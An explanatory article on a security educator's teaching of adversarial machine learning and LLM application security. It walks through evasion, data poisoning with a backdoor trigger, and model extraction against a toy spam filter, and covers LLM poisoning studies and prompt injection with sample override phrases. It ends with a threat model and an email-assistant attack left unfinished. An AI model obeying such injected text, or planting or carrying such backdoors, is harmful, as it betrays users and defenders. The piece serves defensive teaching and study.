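# Gavin Klondike's NetSec Explained: teaching adversarial machine learning and LLM security to security practitioners

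## Gavin Klondike and the NetSec Explained channel

Gavin Klondike, a security consultant known online as GTKlondike, founded and runs NetSec Explained, a blog and YouTube channel on network security. The material is intermediate to advanced, for people who work in security or are training to. Part of the teaching covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. It also covers the security of LLM applications, which connect a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to users, company data and other programs.

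Klondike specialises in penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' systems with their permission to find weak points before attackers do. In 2025 The MLSecOps Podcast's *Beyond Prompt Injection* introduced him as a Principal Security Consultant. AI Village's *Leadership Team* describes him as a senior security consultant and researcher with experience in both attack and defence, and lists him as Workshops Lead. AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists founded in 2018 by Sven Cattell, a mathematician who works on defensive machine learning. It runs talks, workshops and contests at DEF CON, a long-running hacker conference.

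Klondike's consulting work informs his teaching. In a 2023 interview on The Application Security Podcast, *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, he said that he moved in and out of companies every few weeks or months, and that the advice most likely to save a client millions was to do threat modelling. A threat model is a structured account of a system's parts, what could go wrong with each, and what would prevent it. People who do this for a living tend to ask where a new technology sits in the system and what it has permission to access, and Klondike asks the same questions about LLMs.

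Klondike's conference biographies consistently describe the channel's purpose as explaining network security topics above beginner level in an easy-to-understand way. They also describe a research interest in the shortage of skilled security staff, which Klondike hopes to ease by using machine learning to extend what existing analysts can do. The material therefore first introduces machine learning as a tool for defenders. The typical learner knows networks, logs and malware, can probably write some Python, and has never trained a model.

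### The machine-learning terms

A *model* is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. *Training* means setting those numbers from examples. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, or malicious or harmless web addresses. To train a spam classifier, a developer collects messages that people have already labelled and runs a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. The developer then measures how well the model does on labelled messages it has not seen. This last step matters most because a model can do very well on its training examples by memorising them.

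Neural networks, including LLMs, learn by repeated correction. SpecterOps' *A Gentle Crash Course to LLMs* (2025), an introduction for a similar security audience, describes cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error, as the model's surprise when it predicts "cat" and the answer is "dog". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. It is about 0.7 if the model gave "dog" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave "dog" one in a hundred. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and training shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

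An LLM learns in this way to predict the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, from the text before it. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. The text the model receives is called the *prompt*. In most applications, the developer writes a *system prompt* that states what the assistant is for and what it must not do, and the user's message follows. The model processes both as a single sequence of tokens. It may have learned to give the system prompt more weight, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to, and most attacks on LLM applications exploit this.

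Training and operation are normally separate phases, so a model does not change during a conversation. But Steve Wilson, a leader of the OWASP project and a guest alongside Klondike on The Application Security Podcast, pointed out that providers may keep users' conversations and ratings and train on them later.

### From spam filters to attacks on models

The best-documented piece of Klondike's AI teaching is a workshop called "Machine Learning for Security Analysts". Klondike opens the abstract, published by CactusCon, a security conference in Mesa, Arizona, by claiming that over a quarter of detection products have some machine learning built in, while to many analysts the term is just a "mysterious buzzword". The abstract gives no source for the figure, but the argument hardly depends on it, because an analyst who doesn't know how a detector produces its results will struggle to tune it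 or notice when it has stopped working.

Participants build and train their own security models using what the abstract calls a "7-step machine learning process". The abstract leaves the steps to the session, but the exercises are public. Klondike's repository, *Introduction to machine learning for security analysts*, links to three notebooks that run in a web browser, each with a second copy containing the answers. In the first, participants build a spam filter with Scikit-Learn, a Python library that hides most of the mathematics. In the second, they apply the same techniques to malicious web addresses, which shows that the procedure works on more than one kind of data. In the third, they build a spam filter without the library, using the equations on the slides to implement a method called multinomial Naive Bayes.

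That method is simple enough to set out here. For each category $c$, spam or legitimate, the filter computes a score

$$P(c)\,\prod_i P(w_i \mid c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of training messages that belong to the category and $P(w_i \mid c)$ is the frequency of the message's $i$-th word among all the words in that category. The category with the higher score wins. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the rest, which is false of language and does surprisingly little harm to a spam filter. (A working version also adds a small count to every word, so that one unseen word does not reduce the whole product to zero.)

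Suppose 40% of the training messages are spam. "Urgent" makes up 1% of the words in spam and 0.1% of the words in legitimate mail, while "meeting" makes up 0.1% of the words in spam and 0.5% in legitimate mail. The message "urgent meeting" scores 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.001, or four millionths, as spam, and 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.005, or three millionths, as legitimate mail. The filter therefore calls it spam, with a probability of 57%. If the sender writes "meeting" twice, the probability of spam drops to 21% and the message goes through.

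The sender in that example has only worked out which words the filter associates with honest mail, without breaking into anything. This is *evasion*, which means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The defensive exercise is also decent preparation for attack, because a participant who has written the filter by hand can see why evasion works without any further theory.

Klondike covered the attacker's side in a talk called "Hacking with Skynet: How AI Is Empowering Adversaries". The AI Village (2021) schedule lists it as a 50-minute talk at DEF CON 28 on 7 August 2020, although some listings suggest a later date because CactusCon also carried it. The abstract, preserved in the archive record of AI Village's *Hacking with Skynet*, acknowledges that automation has been a boon for defenders, but claims that AI technologies also enhance what attackers can do. Its second claim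 is that the difficulties of defensive machine learning open "new attack surfaces", meaning that a detector with a model inside it gives an attacker one more thing to attack. Only this second claim is strictly about adversarial machine learning, and discussions of "AI and hacking" very often conflate the two.

Klondike taught both defence and attack for years, and most of the dated defensive workshops came after the Skynet talk. He gave a 90-minute introduction to machine learning on each of the three days of AI Village's programme in August 2021. AI Village (2022) lists another workshop, "Automate Detection with Machine Learning", twice in August 2022, and InfoconDB's *Machine Learning for Security Analysts* (2023) records a two-hour session at CactusCon in January 2023.

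Klondike's focus shifted more sharply with LLMs. In 2023 he published a threat model for LLM applications on AI Village's blog and helped write the first OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of the main risks in these applications. He discussed threat modelling again in Threat Modeling Podcast's *Threat modeling for large language model applications* (2024). By 2025, in The MLSecOps Podcast's *Autonomous Agents Beyond the Hype*, he was discussing agents, which are LLMs that choose and carry out actions through software tools.

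### The videos and the rest of the record

Two AI videos on the channel have a firm title and an approximate date: "Get Started in AI CTFs" and "Real-world Attacks on LLM Applications", both of which Klondike promoted in May 2025. A CTF, or capture the flag, is a security contest in which solving a challenge reveals a secret string worth points. The Skynet recording came out on DEF CON's YouTube channel, as Handelman (2020) noted that October in *DEF CON 28 Safe Mode AI Village*, though it is sometimes mistaken for a NetSec Explained video.

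| Date | Title | Form | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2020 | Hacking with Skynet | Talk, 50 minutes | AI Village, DEF CON 28 |
| 6–8 August 2021 | Intro to ML Workshop | Workshop, 90 minutes, three times | AI Village, DEF CON 29 |
| August 2022 | Automate Detection with Machine Learning | Workshop, 90 minutes, twice | AI Village, DEF CON 30 |
| 28 January 2023 | Machine Learning for Security Analysts | Workshop, 120 minutes | CactusCon 11 |
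| August 2023 | OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release | Interview, with Steve Wilson | The Application Security Podcast |
| 2 August 2024 | Threat modeling for large language model applications | Interview, 51 minutes | Threat Modeling Podcast |
| May 2025 (promoted) | Get Started in AI CTFs | Video | NetSec Explained |
| May 2025 (promoted) | Real-world Attacks on LLM Applications | Video | NetSec Explained |
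| 2025 | Beyond Prompt Injection; Autonomous Agents Beyond the Hype | Interview in two parts | The MLSecOps Podcast |

Klondike's arguments about LLMs are documented mainly outside the channel, in the threat model, the OWASP entries and the interviews. A video title such as "Real-world Attacks on LLM Applications" is consistent with those arguments, but it does not show which attacks the video covers or what he says about them.

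The channel's name is also on a GitHub reading list, "Attacking-and-Defending-Generative-AI". Starlog's *Inside the LLM Security Arsenal* points to the list, but the article reads as machine-written and is poor evidence for anything beyond the list's existence.

### The teaching method

Klondike tends to explain new ideas through ones that security workers already know. The clearest example is his advice on building LLMs into applications. Developers often treat an LLM as an ordinary function that does one predictable thing. On The Application Security Podcast, Klondike told them to treat it "like another user", or like a personal assistant, so that if the assistant should not see a certain file, neither should the model. Developers can apply this rule without knowing how neural networks work.

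Klondike's other comparisons in the interview also link AI risks to problems that listeners recognise and roughly know how to handle. He likens the danger of displaying a model's answer in a web page to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack in which text that one person saves on a site runs as code in another person's browser. He treats a model downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the same suspicion as unaudited code from GitHub, because one common file format for models can run an attacker's commands as it loads.

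Klondike sees a limit to the comparison between an LLM and a user. He complains that developers assume an LLM is magic or "a tiny human in a box", and to correct them he recommends the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers letters in Chinese by following a rule book, and the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Klondike concludes that the man understands nothing and that an LLM likewise manipulates symbols without grasping the context. He calls this the fundamental reason why one model cannot be trusted to keep two customers' data apart.

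Klondike's use of the Chinese Room is the weakest piece of teaching in the interview. He presents the answer as settled, but philosophers still dispute what the thought experiment proves (a standard reply is that the whole system understands, even if the man does not). The security advice does not depend on it. People who understand a conversation can still be talked into handing over files they should have kept, which is why a sensible company puts the access check in the filing system instead of relying on the clerk's judgement. Klondike recommends the same approach for LLMs, with the user proving their identity to the data store, outside the model, and the model able to fetch only what that user could have fetched. The personal-assistant comparison is enough to support this recommendation without the Chinese Room.

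Learners start practicing early and need little preparation. The workshop notebooks require only a browser, as do two games by other developers that Klondike recommended in the interview. In doublespeak.chat, the player has to get a model to reveal its name. In Gandalf, from the AI security company Lakera, the player has to extract a password protected by a series of defenses. Both games teach players through experience what a system prompt is. The model's instructions contain a secret and tell it not to reveal that secret, and players learn that this instruction does little to protect it.

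### Reach

There is plenty of evidence that other people value this teaching, though its strength varies. The DEF CON workshops are weaker evidence than they appear, because Klondike helps run the organisation that scheduled them. CactusCon's invitations are stronger evidence, as are his interviews on three podcasts between 2023 and 2025 and a session of his *Machine Learning for Security Analysts* for a Linux user group in Phoenix. His wording may well have reached more people through the OWASP list than through any video. He told The Application Security Podcast that he and a couple of other people wrote the list's first two entries, on prompt injection and insecure output handling.

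This evidence concerns Klondike's standing with organisers and hosts, not the size of his audience. Klondike said about 2,000 hackers attended AI Village's 2023 exercise in attacking language models, but they came for the event and may never have heard of NetSec Explained. Invitations and attendance figures are no substitute for the channel's subscriber and view counts, and they do not show whether analysts who took the workshop ran their detection products any better afterwards.

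## Evasion, data poisoning and model extraction

Introductions to adversarial machine learning usually cover three attacks, which differ in what the attacker can access. In evasion, the attacker controls only the input, like the sender who got past the Naive Bayes filter by writing "meeting" twice. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In model extraction, the attacker can only query the model, and copies it or learns its parameters by sending inputs and recording the outputs. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, divides the field in much the same way, drawing on experience defending Gmail.

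### One spam filter, attacked three ways

The spam filter in this example is invented, and small enough to attack by hand. It adds up evidence from the words in a message and turns the total into a probability of spam:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the message contains word $i$ and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is that word's weight, and $b$, the bias, is the score of an empty message. The bias is −1.0. "Free" has a weight of 2.0 and "winner" 1.5, while "meeting" has −1.2, "agenda" −0.9 and "thanks" −0.8. The filter blocks a message when $p$ is above one half, which happens when $s$ is above zero. (Taking logarithms turns the Naive Bayes filter from Klondike's workshop into much the same kind of sum.)

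The message "free winner" scores −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, so $p$ is 0.92 and the filter blocks it. To evade the filter, the spammer adds "meeting", "agenda" and "thanks", which lowers the score by 2.9 to −0.4. Now $p$ is 0.40, and the message goes through still containing "free winner". The spammer needs all three harmless words, because any two would leave the score above zero.

Spammers have tried this on Gmail. Bursztein describes one who noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer filled the invisible first one with the names of reputable domains. AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a contest page from 2026, traces this kind of padding to a public report of 2004 and calls it "bayesian poisoning", a misleading name because the spammer never touches the training data. Replacing Naive Bayes with a different type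 of model, as the page recommends, is not enough by itself, because padding beats the logistic regression filter here just as easily.

To poison the filter, the attacker must get messages into its training data. If the service retrains on users' reports, an attacker with enough accounts can send messages containing "free" and mark them all as legitimate. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels, so the weight of "free" falls, say from 2.0 to −0.6. If nothing else changes, the original "free winner" now scores −0.1, $p$ is 0.48, and the filter delivers the message unaltered. Other people's spam containing "free" also becomes more likely to get through.

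A more careful attacker can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose the mislabelled messages all contain the nonsense word "qzx", and training gives it a weight of −4.0. "Free winner" still scores 2.5, but "free winner qzx" scores −1.5, so $p$ is 0.18 and the message passes.

Bursztein recommends defending against poisoning by limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. Developers should also compare each new classifier with the previous one, and not launch it if it fails on a fixed set of curated examples. Testing on these examples would probably reveal the damage to "free", but it would miss the backdoor unless the set included "qzx".

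Extraction takes only a little algebra. Rearranging the formula for $p$ gives $\log(p/(1-p)) = s$, so if the filter reports its probability, the attacker can work out the score. An empty message gives the bias. A message of one word gives the bias plus that word's weight, and subtracting the bias leaves the weight. Six queries recover all six parameters:

| Query | Probability returned | Score | Parameter recovered |
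|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.269 | −1.0 | bias −1.0 |
| free | 0.731 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| winner | 0.622 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| meeting | 0.100 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| agenda | 0.130 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| thanks | 0.142 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

With the copy, the attacker can plan an evasion offline, without sending many test messages that might alert the defenders. Bursztein advises revealing as little as possible, which means withholding details such as confidence values, and limiting how often anyone can probe the system. If the filter answers only "spam" or "not spam", each query shows only whether the score is above or below zero. The attacker then can't recover the exact parameters, because doubling all six would leave every verdict unchanged. A patient attacker could still learn which combinations of words get through.

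### Neural networks

A neural network has no single weight for each part of its input, so an attacker who knows its parameters uses the gradient instead. The attacker runs backpropagation as in training, but holds the parameters still and calculates how the loss would change if the input moved slightly:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and $L$ is the loss measured against the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether making each pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss. Taking the sign reduces this to +1 or −1, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step, which is small. Every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Words can't be changed in small steps, so on text the gradient can only help choose which word to swap.

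Many changes, each too small to see, can add up to a wrong answer. In an additive model like the spam filter, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 150,000 inputs (a small colour photograph), an average weight size of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the shift is 15, six times the score of "free winner". *D3FC0N30 CTF Writeup*, by the contest entrant abdali, quotes the paper behind the method, which attributes the weakness to networks' "linear nature". According to the quoted passage, the altered inputs also tend to fool other models, even ones with a different design and different training data.

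Copying a large network exactly is much harder than copying the spam filter, which took six logarithms and five subtractions. A large network may have billions of parameters, and each affects the output only in combination with many others, so the attacker has to solve a huge system of nonlinear equations. Even a complete record of the network's outputs would not determine the parameters, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the network's behaviour. Many services also return only a label or some text, without the probabilities.

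Attackers usually settle for an approximate copy of the target model. They query the target, train their own model on its answers and keep refining it. Bursztein cites research in which this worked against most kinds of model, including deep networks. Because an input altered to fool one model can also fool another, the copy can be good enough for planning an evasion. But few real attackers seem to do this. AI Village considers adversarial attacks of this kind beyond the abilities of most attackers, who can often find an easier method.

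### Learning the attacks through contests

In a machine learning CTF, the organisers set up a model, describe a goal and release the flag when an entry meets it, so learners find out at once whether their attack works. NetSec Explained has a video on the subject, "Get Started in AI CTFs", but the title does not indicate which contests or methods the video recommends.

The channel's part in one contest is better documented. AI Village and NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the chipmaker's own machine-learning products, ran a month-long capture-the-flag contest for DEF CON 30 in August 2022. The contest, held on the data-science competition site Kaggle, had 22 challenges and $25,000 in prizes, and drew more than 3,000 entrants from over 70 countries. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* lists NetSec Explained among the groups whose members made the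 challenges, but doesn't credit particular challenges to anyone. Klondike also taught a workshop for analysts at DEF CON 30.

The challenge texts, which abdali reproduces, cover all three attacks. In Hotterdog, entrants altered a picture of a character called Chester so that a classifier would label it a hot dog but a person would still see Chester. abdali used the gradient-sign method for this. Two other challenges taught data poisoning. In Bad to Good, entrants tampered with school records to get a pupil classed as a good student. In Token, they had to make a model treat the word "SECRETKEY" as positive by deleting only two rows of its data. In Theft, which combined extraction and evasion, entrants had to steal an image model and use it to pass off an owl as a turtle.

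Hotdog, an easier version of the Chester puzzle, had a less mathematical solution. abdali uploaded a photograph of a real hot dog. The server didn't check that the picture was of Chester, a kind of mistake familiar to web developers, so it accepted the photograph.

No one solved the Crop2 challenge during the contest. Entrants received a poisoned image-cropping model and one example of its training data, and had to reconstruct the poisoned sample from more than 800 billion possibilities. After the contest closed, the organisers hinted that the colours probably came from the default palettes of a common plotting library. That cut the search to hundreds of thousands of possibilities, and someone solved the challenge within hours.

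*Kaggle DEFCON31* (Repossi, 2023) reports 27 challenges and 1,345 entrants for the next edition. AI Village has since tried other formats. In AI Cyber League, each team runs a service that screens messages to a chatbot, and also attacks the other teams' services. About 60,000 mostly harmless messages arrive over two hours, and a team that blocks too many of them is penalised. The organisers argue that fixed datasets cannot capture attackers' constant innovation, which is a fair criticism of the 2022 contest as training for defenders. AI Village's *HalCTF*, announced for DEF CON 34, requires entrants to build AI agents that capture the flags on their own.

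Popularity does not show that CTFs teach the subject well. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined this in two small studies, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They first surveyed 12 professionals from security, privacy or machine learning. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, most often through social media, and none named CTFs as a source. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the attack that best described the danger to them, two chose evasion and one chose extraction.

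The paper also reports that a background in security is associated with greater concern about these attacks, but its figures do not establish this. One of the seven people with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one. The published value of 0.035 is only the probability of that exact table of answers. Fisher's exact test, the method the paper names, adds the probabilities of all tables that are at least as unlikely. The total is about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The reported link between students' fields of study and their liking for CTFs relies on the same shortcut.

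Those students took part in the second study. All 15 were at Carnegie Mellon University, and 14 had CTF experience. They had 15 minutes for each of two new challenges. In the easier one, they had to feed sentences to a text classifier that retrained after every input, until it was 80% confident on six test cases, and 12 succeeded. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified orders for the best-selling cookie, and nobody succeeded. Afterwards the students were more positive about CTFs as a way to learn about machine learning, but slightly less positive about them as a way to learn security.

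This modestly supports Klondike's way of teaching. The students stayed interested, but the researchers asked for their opinions rather than testing their knowledge, and had no comparison group taught another way. The only exercise that anyone finished did not require an attack. Given that hints helped with Crop2, a guided exercise with a worked answer, like the notebooks from Klondike's workshop, is probably a better place to start than a contest. If the 12 professionals are at all typical, contests may also fail to reach many of the working analysts the channel is meant for.

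### The dispute over data poisoning

The professionals chose poisoning as the main danger, whereas Klondike left it out of his 2023 threat model for LLM applications. In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, written under the name GTKlondike, he explained that the threat model assumes the LLM is already complete, so problems in training fall outside it. He also wanted evidence that poisoning happens.

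Klondike thought that to poison a model, an attacker would need a developer's access to the training data, or developers would have to accept data directly from untrusted sources. His example of accepting untrusted data was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and, as Kakkad and colleagues recount, was posting abuse within a day. Before adding poisoning to the list, Klondike asked for a recent CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) or a real example from "outside of a purely academic space". He accepted that poisoning was possible but doubted that it was common enough to include.

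The argument about scope works for a company that rents a finished model and never trains it, but it works less well for the application Klondike describes. His stated assumptions include a model that is private or fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) and stored conversations that help improve future models. A developer who trains on users' conversations accepts data from untrusted sources, as Microsoft did with Tay.

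By 2023 there was also evidence of poisoning from outside academia, though it concerned an older kind of model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Spammers later tried something similar on Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. But these were attempts, and Gmail's filter was not an LLM, so Klondike could still reasonably ask for more evidence before listing poisoning as a common risk of LLM applications.

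Later research has changed estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier studies measured it as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer because planting even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

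The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

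An attacker who can get 250 web pages into a training set therefore doesn't need a developer's access, so the other route Klondike describes, untrusted data, looks much easier than it did in 2023. But the attack aimed only to produce gibberish, and further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor that made a model switch to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

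Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

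They found a similar effect in an image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called 9.8% of them 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The proposed explanation is that in the poisoned examples the trigger and the task always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. Training tends to attach the behaviour to the task, and it does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule the task out and leave the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where $L$ is the share of the behaviour that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

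$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper's illustrative values are $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. The experiments partly support this, since training with general instruction data instead of the ordinary number lists produced no German.

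A company that fine-tunes a model on data from several suppliers could therefore test each batch separately, find nothing and still end up with a backdoor. But the experiments used only the digit classifier and two small language models, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves, so this is still not the real-world case Klondike asked for.

Reports of poisoned LLMs outside the laboratory rest on weak evidence. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that DeepSeek's R1 model absorbed a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own content rules), but they infer this from the model's answers, and the collection was Pliny's own. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in AI models, but its summary is machine-written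 and gives little detail.

Some alleged cases are not training-data poisoning. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours. Ordinary retraining takes longer than that, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search.

At the end of 2026, no one has yet met Klondike's request for a well-documented case of LLM poisoning. He had reason to leave poisoning off a list of common risks for applications that use a finished model. Developers who fine-tune on users' conversations or on text from the open web should add poisoning back to the list, because they are giving attackers the kind of access that spammers used against Gmail.

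## Prompt injection and the threat model of an LLM application

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data can often still get text into its input. *Prompt injection* is input text that makes an LLM follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a user who orders a translation app to ignore its directions and answer "Haha pwned!!" In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, document or email, and an innocent user sets off the attack by asking the LLM to summarise it. The threat-modelling consultant Adam Shostack keeps a harmless example on his own website, a comment that asks any LLM summarising the page to praise his training courses. He quotes it in *PHANTOM-B* (2026).

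A jailbreak targets the model's own content rules, as when a user gets a napalm recipe out of a chatbot by claiming that a grandmother used to teach it. Prompt injection need not break any content rule. For example, an attacker might email a stranger's assistant an order to forward the stranger's mail, and forwarding mail is a normal task for an assistant. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection against injection.

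Many security writers do not separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. In his 2023 post for AI Village, Klondike classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and OWASP (2023) gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. IBM treats them as different techniques. In April 2025 Klondike asked the field to settle these definitions, and a month later he promoted the channel's video "Real-world Attacks on LLM Applications". People were still arguing about the definitions in August 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison's blog carried a correction to a report of an attack on a coding agent (Willison, 2026). A reader had pointed out that the model never followed instructions from the hostile website, so the attack was not classic prompt injection.

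### Why filters fall short

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types, a visitor can type a name followed by a command to delete the customer table, and the database may run it. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program first sends the command with a blank where the name will go. The database fixes the command's structure before the blank is filled, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a value, even if it looks like a command.

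An LLM has no separate place for data, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are only more tokens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. According to the NCSC, marking the data, detecting attacks and training models to favour genuine instructions all impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it.

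Filtering by phrase fails because the same instruction can be written in many ways. In course notes on LLM security, LMU (Loyola Marymount University) points out that a filter for "ignore previous instructions" will miss the same order in Chinese, in Irish or in an encoding such as Base64. Matching a phrase also doesn't establish intent, since "print the system prompt" could come from an attacker or from a developer fixing a fault. A second LLM can catch more paraphrases than a list of phrases can, but it also has to read the hostile text, so the attacker can try to fool both models.

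The NCSC prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate privileges on the attacker's behalf. The term emphasizes the program's privileges, as Klondike had in 2023.

### Klondike's 2023 threat model

Klondike wrote *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* in the week after OWASP started its LLM project. The project's members were debating which behaviours were vulnerabilities and which were just how LLMs work. He defined a vulnerability as a weakness in a system or in its procedures, controls or implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source".

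The post starts with a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's parts and the data that moves between them. The LLM is in the middle, surrounded by external prompt sources (users, websites, the bodies of emails), server-side functions (code that the application runs at the model's request) and private data. Klondike draws a *trust boundary* between the LLM and each of the other three parts. Data that crosses a trust boundary needs checking because the two sides are not equally trusted. He labels the boundaries TB01 for external sources, TB02 for functions and TB03 for private data.

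He then states his assumptions. The application follows OWASP's standard advice for websites, so he leaves out ordinary web flaws. It checks who may use the LLM, but nothing checks the traffic between the LLM and the other internal parts, and there is no content filter between the model and its functions or data. He says this was common in recent applications. Attackers may also get unrestricted access to the model's API. The most useful assumption is that text from websites and emails counts as external even when the application itself retrieves it. A developer might otherwise trust an email because the company's own software delivered it.

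Klondike finds threats with STRIDE, a checklist that security teams have relied on for over 25 years. At each boundary, he goes through its categories for the parts on both sides, noting strengths and weaknesses. The right-hand column here shows how the categories apply to an imaginary email assistant.

| STRIDE category | What the attacker does | With an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Uses another person's identity | Writes to it as the user's manager |
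| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Gets it to alter a calendar entry |
| Repudiation | Acts without leaving a trail back | Gets it to delete a file, so that the log names only the user |
| Information disclosure | Reads something private | Gets it to fetch a confidential document |
| Denial of service | Keeps legitimate users out | Floods it with long messages |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains access reserved for others | Gets it to run an administrator's command |

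Klondike set denial of service aside for the exercise. The other five categories produced seven vulnerabilities.

| No. | Boundary | Vulnerability | Klondike's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TB01 | Users can override the system prompt (prompt injection) | Limit the damage: restrict the data and actions the model can request |
| 2 | TB01 | Users can change settings such as answer length or the choice of model | Expose fewer settings and filter outside input |
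| 3 | TB01 | Users type private information into a third party's service | Warn them at sign-up and at every connection |
| 4 | TB01 | The model cannot hold back sensitive information | Keep restricted data out of training and put access controls on the data sources |
| 5 | TB02, TB03 | Outsiders can control the model's output through the prompt | Treat all output as untrusted and restrict it before any function uses it |
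| 6 | TB02 | Results from functions can go straight back into the model | Filter the results and remove sensitive information |
| 7 | TB03 | The model has no concept of authorisation | Treat it like a typical user and check permissions before giving it data |

The entries are uneven. Number 3 describes a user habit that warnings may not change much. Number 6 is muddled because its title refers to a function's output and its explanation to the input. But number 5 contains the post's central claim, that an LLM's output is as untrusted as its input. Anyone who can write part of the prompt can influence the answer, so the answer deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text the model has read. Klondike makes TB01 a two-way boundary because an attacker can use the model's answer to send malicious code to a user's browser. At TB02, an application that passes the answer to a function such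 as `exec()`, which runs text as code, lets an attacker run code on its server.

Ordinary code outside the model therefore has to enforce permissions. Klondike acknowledged that this does not prevent the injection itself, writing that there was "not a lot we can do directly" about it. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) likewise argued that the LLM should always sit inside its own security boundary, because anyone who supplies input can influence the output.

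### An attack on an email assistant

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant can also search company documents and send messages. One email from an outsider contains instructions to find the file "Salary review" and send it to the outsider's address.

| Step | Boundary | Control |
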